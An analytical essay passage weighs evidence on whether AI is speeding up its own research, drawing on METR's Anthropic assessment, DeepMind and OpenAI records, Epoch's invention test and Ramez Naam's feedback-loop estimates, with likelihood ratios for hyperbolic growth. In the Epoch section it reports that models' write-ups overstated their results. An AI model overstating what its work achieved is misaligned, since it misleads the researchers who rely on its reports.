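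Advocates of the loop can reply that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as quickly as the cost of AI labour, the ratio in the middle row goes back to 1.1. This reply works for small experiments but not for those that have to be as large as the newest models, because companies use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save compute.

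The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues for a strong loop. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because it rewards persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields, and its results are easy to check. Today's AI works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't rest, so one automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work per week as a human. But if labour and computing power matter equally, 50 times the labour raises research output only sevenfold. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but sustaining it would require more chips.

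In OpenAI's November 2026 update on research acceleration, the company's researchers said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If output depends equally on labour and computing power, losing that much computing power would reduce output by 16%, and losing that many staff would reduce it by 23%. The agents would then be raising output by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. If output were proportional to whichever input the team gave up, the factor would be 1.4 to 1.7. Answers about hypothetical trades are unreliable, but these suggest that the agents are useful and have not yet made research several times faster.

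Work that doesn't involve code could be another bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research from how much more code the company writes. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the code they write. A larger increase means either that researchers are using code to replace other work, for example by testing more ideas, or that much of the extra code is worth little. It's impossible to tell which from the amount of code alone, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model's conclusion.

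### Anthropic's acceleration

Controlled trials would be the clearest way to measure AI's effect on research, but they have become difficult to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models, unlike those of early 2025, speed up software developers, and that METR's trial design was no longer reliable. METR therefore turned to a company's internal records.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to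 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier Anthropic document reported 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working alone. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

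Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought too much was missing, and that Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence. METR says that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like acceleration.

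The public evidence doesn't show whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a continuing acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points well. That fit reflects a larger model and a moderate acceleration, with no sign that the trend keeps getting steeper.

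If progress is hyperbolic, METR's estimate implies a critical time. On a hyperbola, the time left halves when the growth rate doubles, so the time left after a doubling equals the time the doubling took. The middle of METR's earlier period is December 2024, 22 months before October 2026, so the critical time would be 22 months after October 2026, in August 2028. With a speed-up of 3 instead of 2, it would be September 2027, and with 1.3 it would be late 2032. This method gives a date whenever the growth rate has risen, even if it rose in a single step, so the date can't be used to test the hypothesis.

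A doubling that is mostly due to AI might occur 60% of the time if hyperbolic growth had begun and 25% of the time if it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. The missing evidence and the possibility of a slow start reduce the ratio to about 2, which would raise a prior of 5% to just under 10%. Still, the doubling is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz notes that even METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

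### Google's records and a test of invention

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

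*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports a different emphasis. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI has become much more useful since October, or if it is replacing work that would otherwise have cost more. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make such claims.

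DeepMind's steady index is more likely under steady growth than under hyperbolic growth. If feedback had made AI progress hyperbolic, two leading companies with similar tools should both show it, though Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research. A ratio of 0.6 for the October finding seems reasonable, and the later remark might raise the combined ratio to 0.7.

Doing more of the routine work also doesn't mean that models can come up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results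 are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

AI driving a hyperbolic acceleration on its own would probably have done better. AI that only helps people could still speed up research a great deal while failing this test, and a single task is a small sample. The ratio is about 0.8. The result is almost uninformative about whether an explosion will follow full automation, though it does suggest that full automation had not yet arrived.

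### Real research tasks

OpenAI's records show rapid improvement from a modest level. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

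A 46% success rate on tasks that take two to four hours implies a time horizon of between two and three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The horizons differ partly because METR's timings come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that an expert in the task's field might finish it up to ten times faster.

The gap is wider when agents must succeed 80% of the time. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, calculates that they meet this standard only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into time horizons give figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A fixed gap would only delay a singularity. Time horizons grow 33-fold in five doublings, which take 18 months at the pace of METR's benchmark. But Naam finds that the gap is growing,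 because OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, benchmark curves will overstate how quickly AI is learning to do research.

This evidence counts mildly against hyperbolic growth, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8. Two readings of OpenAI's success rates are too few to show whether improvement is accelerating, and Naam's series covers only a few months.

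### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is a strength of 1, the loop's current strength is about 0.1 to 0.2. A 10% improvement would then lead to a further improvement of 1% to 2%, then 0.1% to 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%. AI would therefore speed up progress a little without starting an explosion.

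Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. In September, less than six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration.

METR's estimate implies a stronger loop than Naam's. Suppose again that efficiency used to triple every year, and that ideas get harder to find in proportion to efficiency (β = 1). The calculation then has four steps:

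1. A year at twice the old pace raises efficiency ninefold, so ideas become nine times harder to find.
2. To make progress twice as fast despite this, effective research effort has to rise 18-fold.
3. Growth in staff and computing power, which used to keep the pace steady, supplies a factor of 3, so AI must have supplied the remaining factor of 6.
4. To sustain itself without more people or chips, the loop would have needed AI to supply a factor of 9.

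On a logarithmic scale, 6 is about 80% of the way to 9, so the loop's strength is 0.8. A speed-up of 1.3 would give a strength of 0.4, and a speed-up of 3 would put it at the threshold. So a company can double its pace with AI's help and the loop can still be too weak to keep going without more people and chips.

Naam later replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and that Garicano and Imas can explain much of it by faster growth in spending and other inputs. If those inputs had contributed a factor of 9 instead of 3, AI would have contributed only a factor of 2, and the loop's strength would be 0.3. That is still above Naam's range, but close enough that different assumptions about β could explain the difference.

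Naam's estimate shouldn't get a full likelihood ratio of its own, because it relies partly on the same OpenAI data as the evidence on research tasks. If treated as a separate result, it might have a ratio of 0.8. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and may be doing so again. The loop's strength could also change quickly, because it depends on how much of the research AI can do. In the calculation from METR's estimate, a small rise in AI's contribution, from a factor of 6 to a factor of 9, would reach the threshold.
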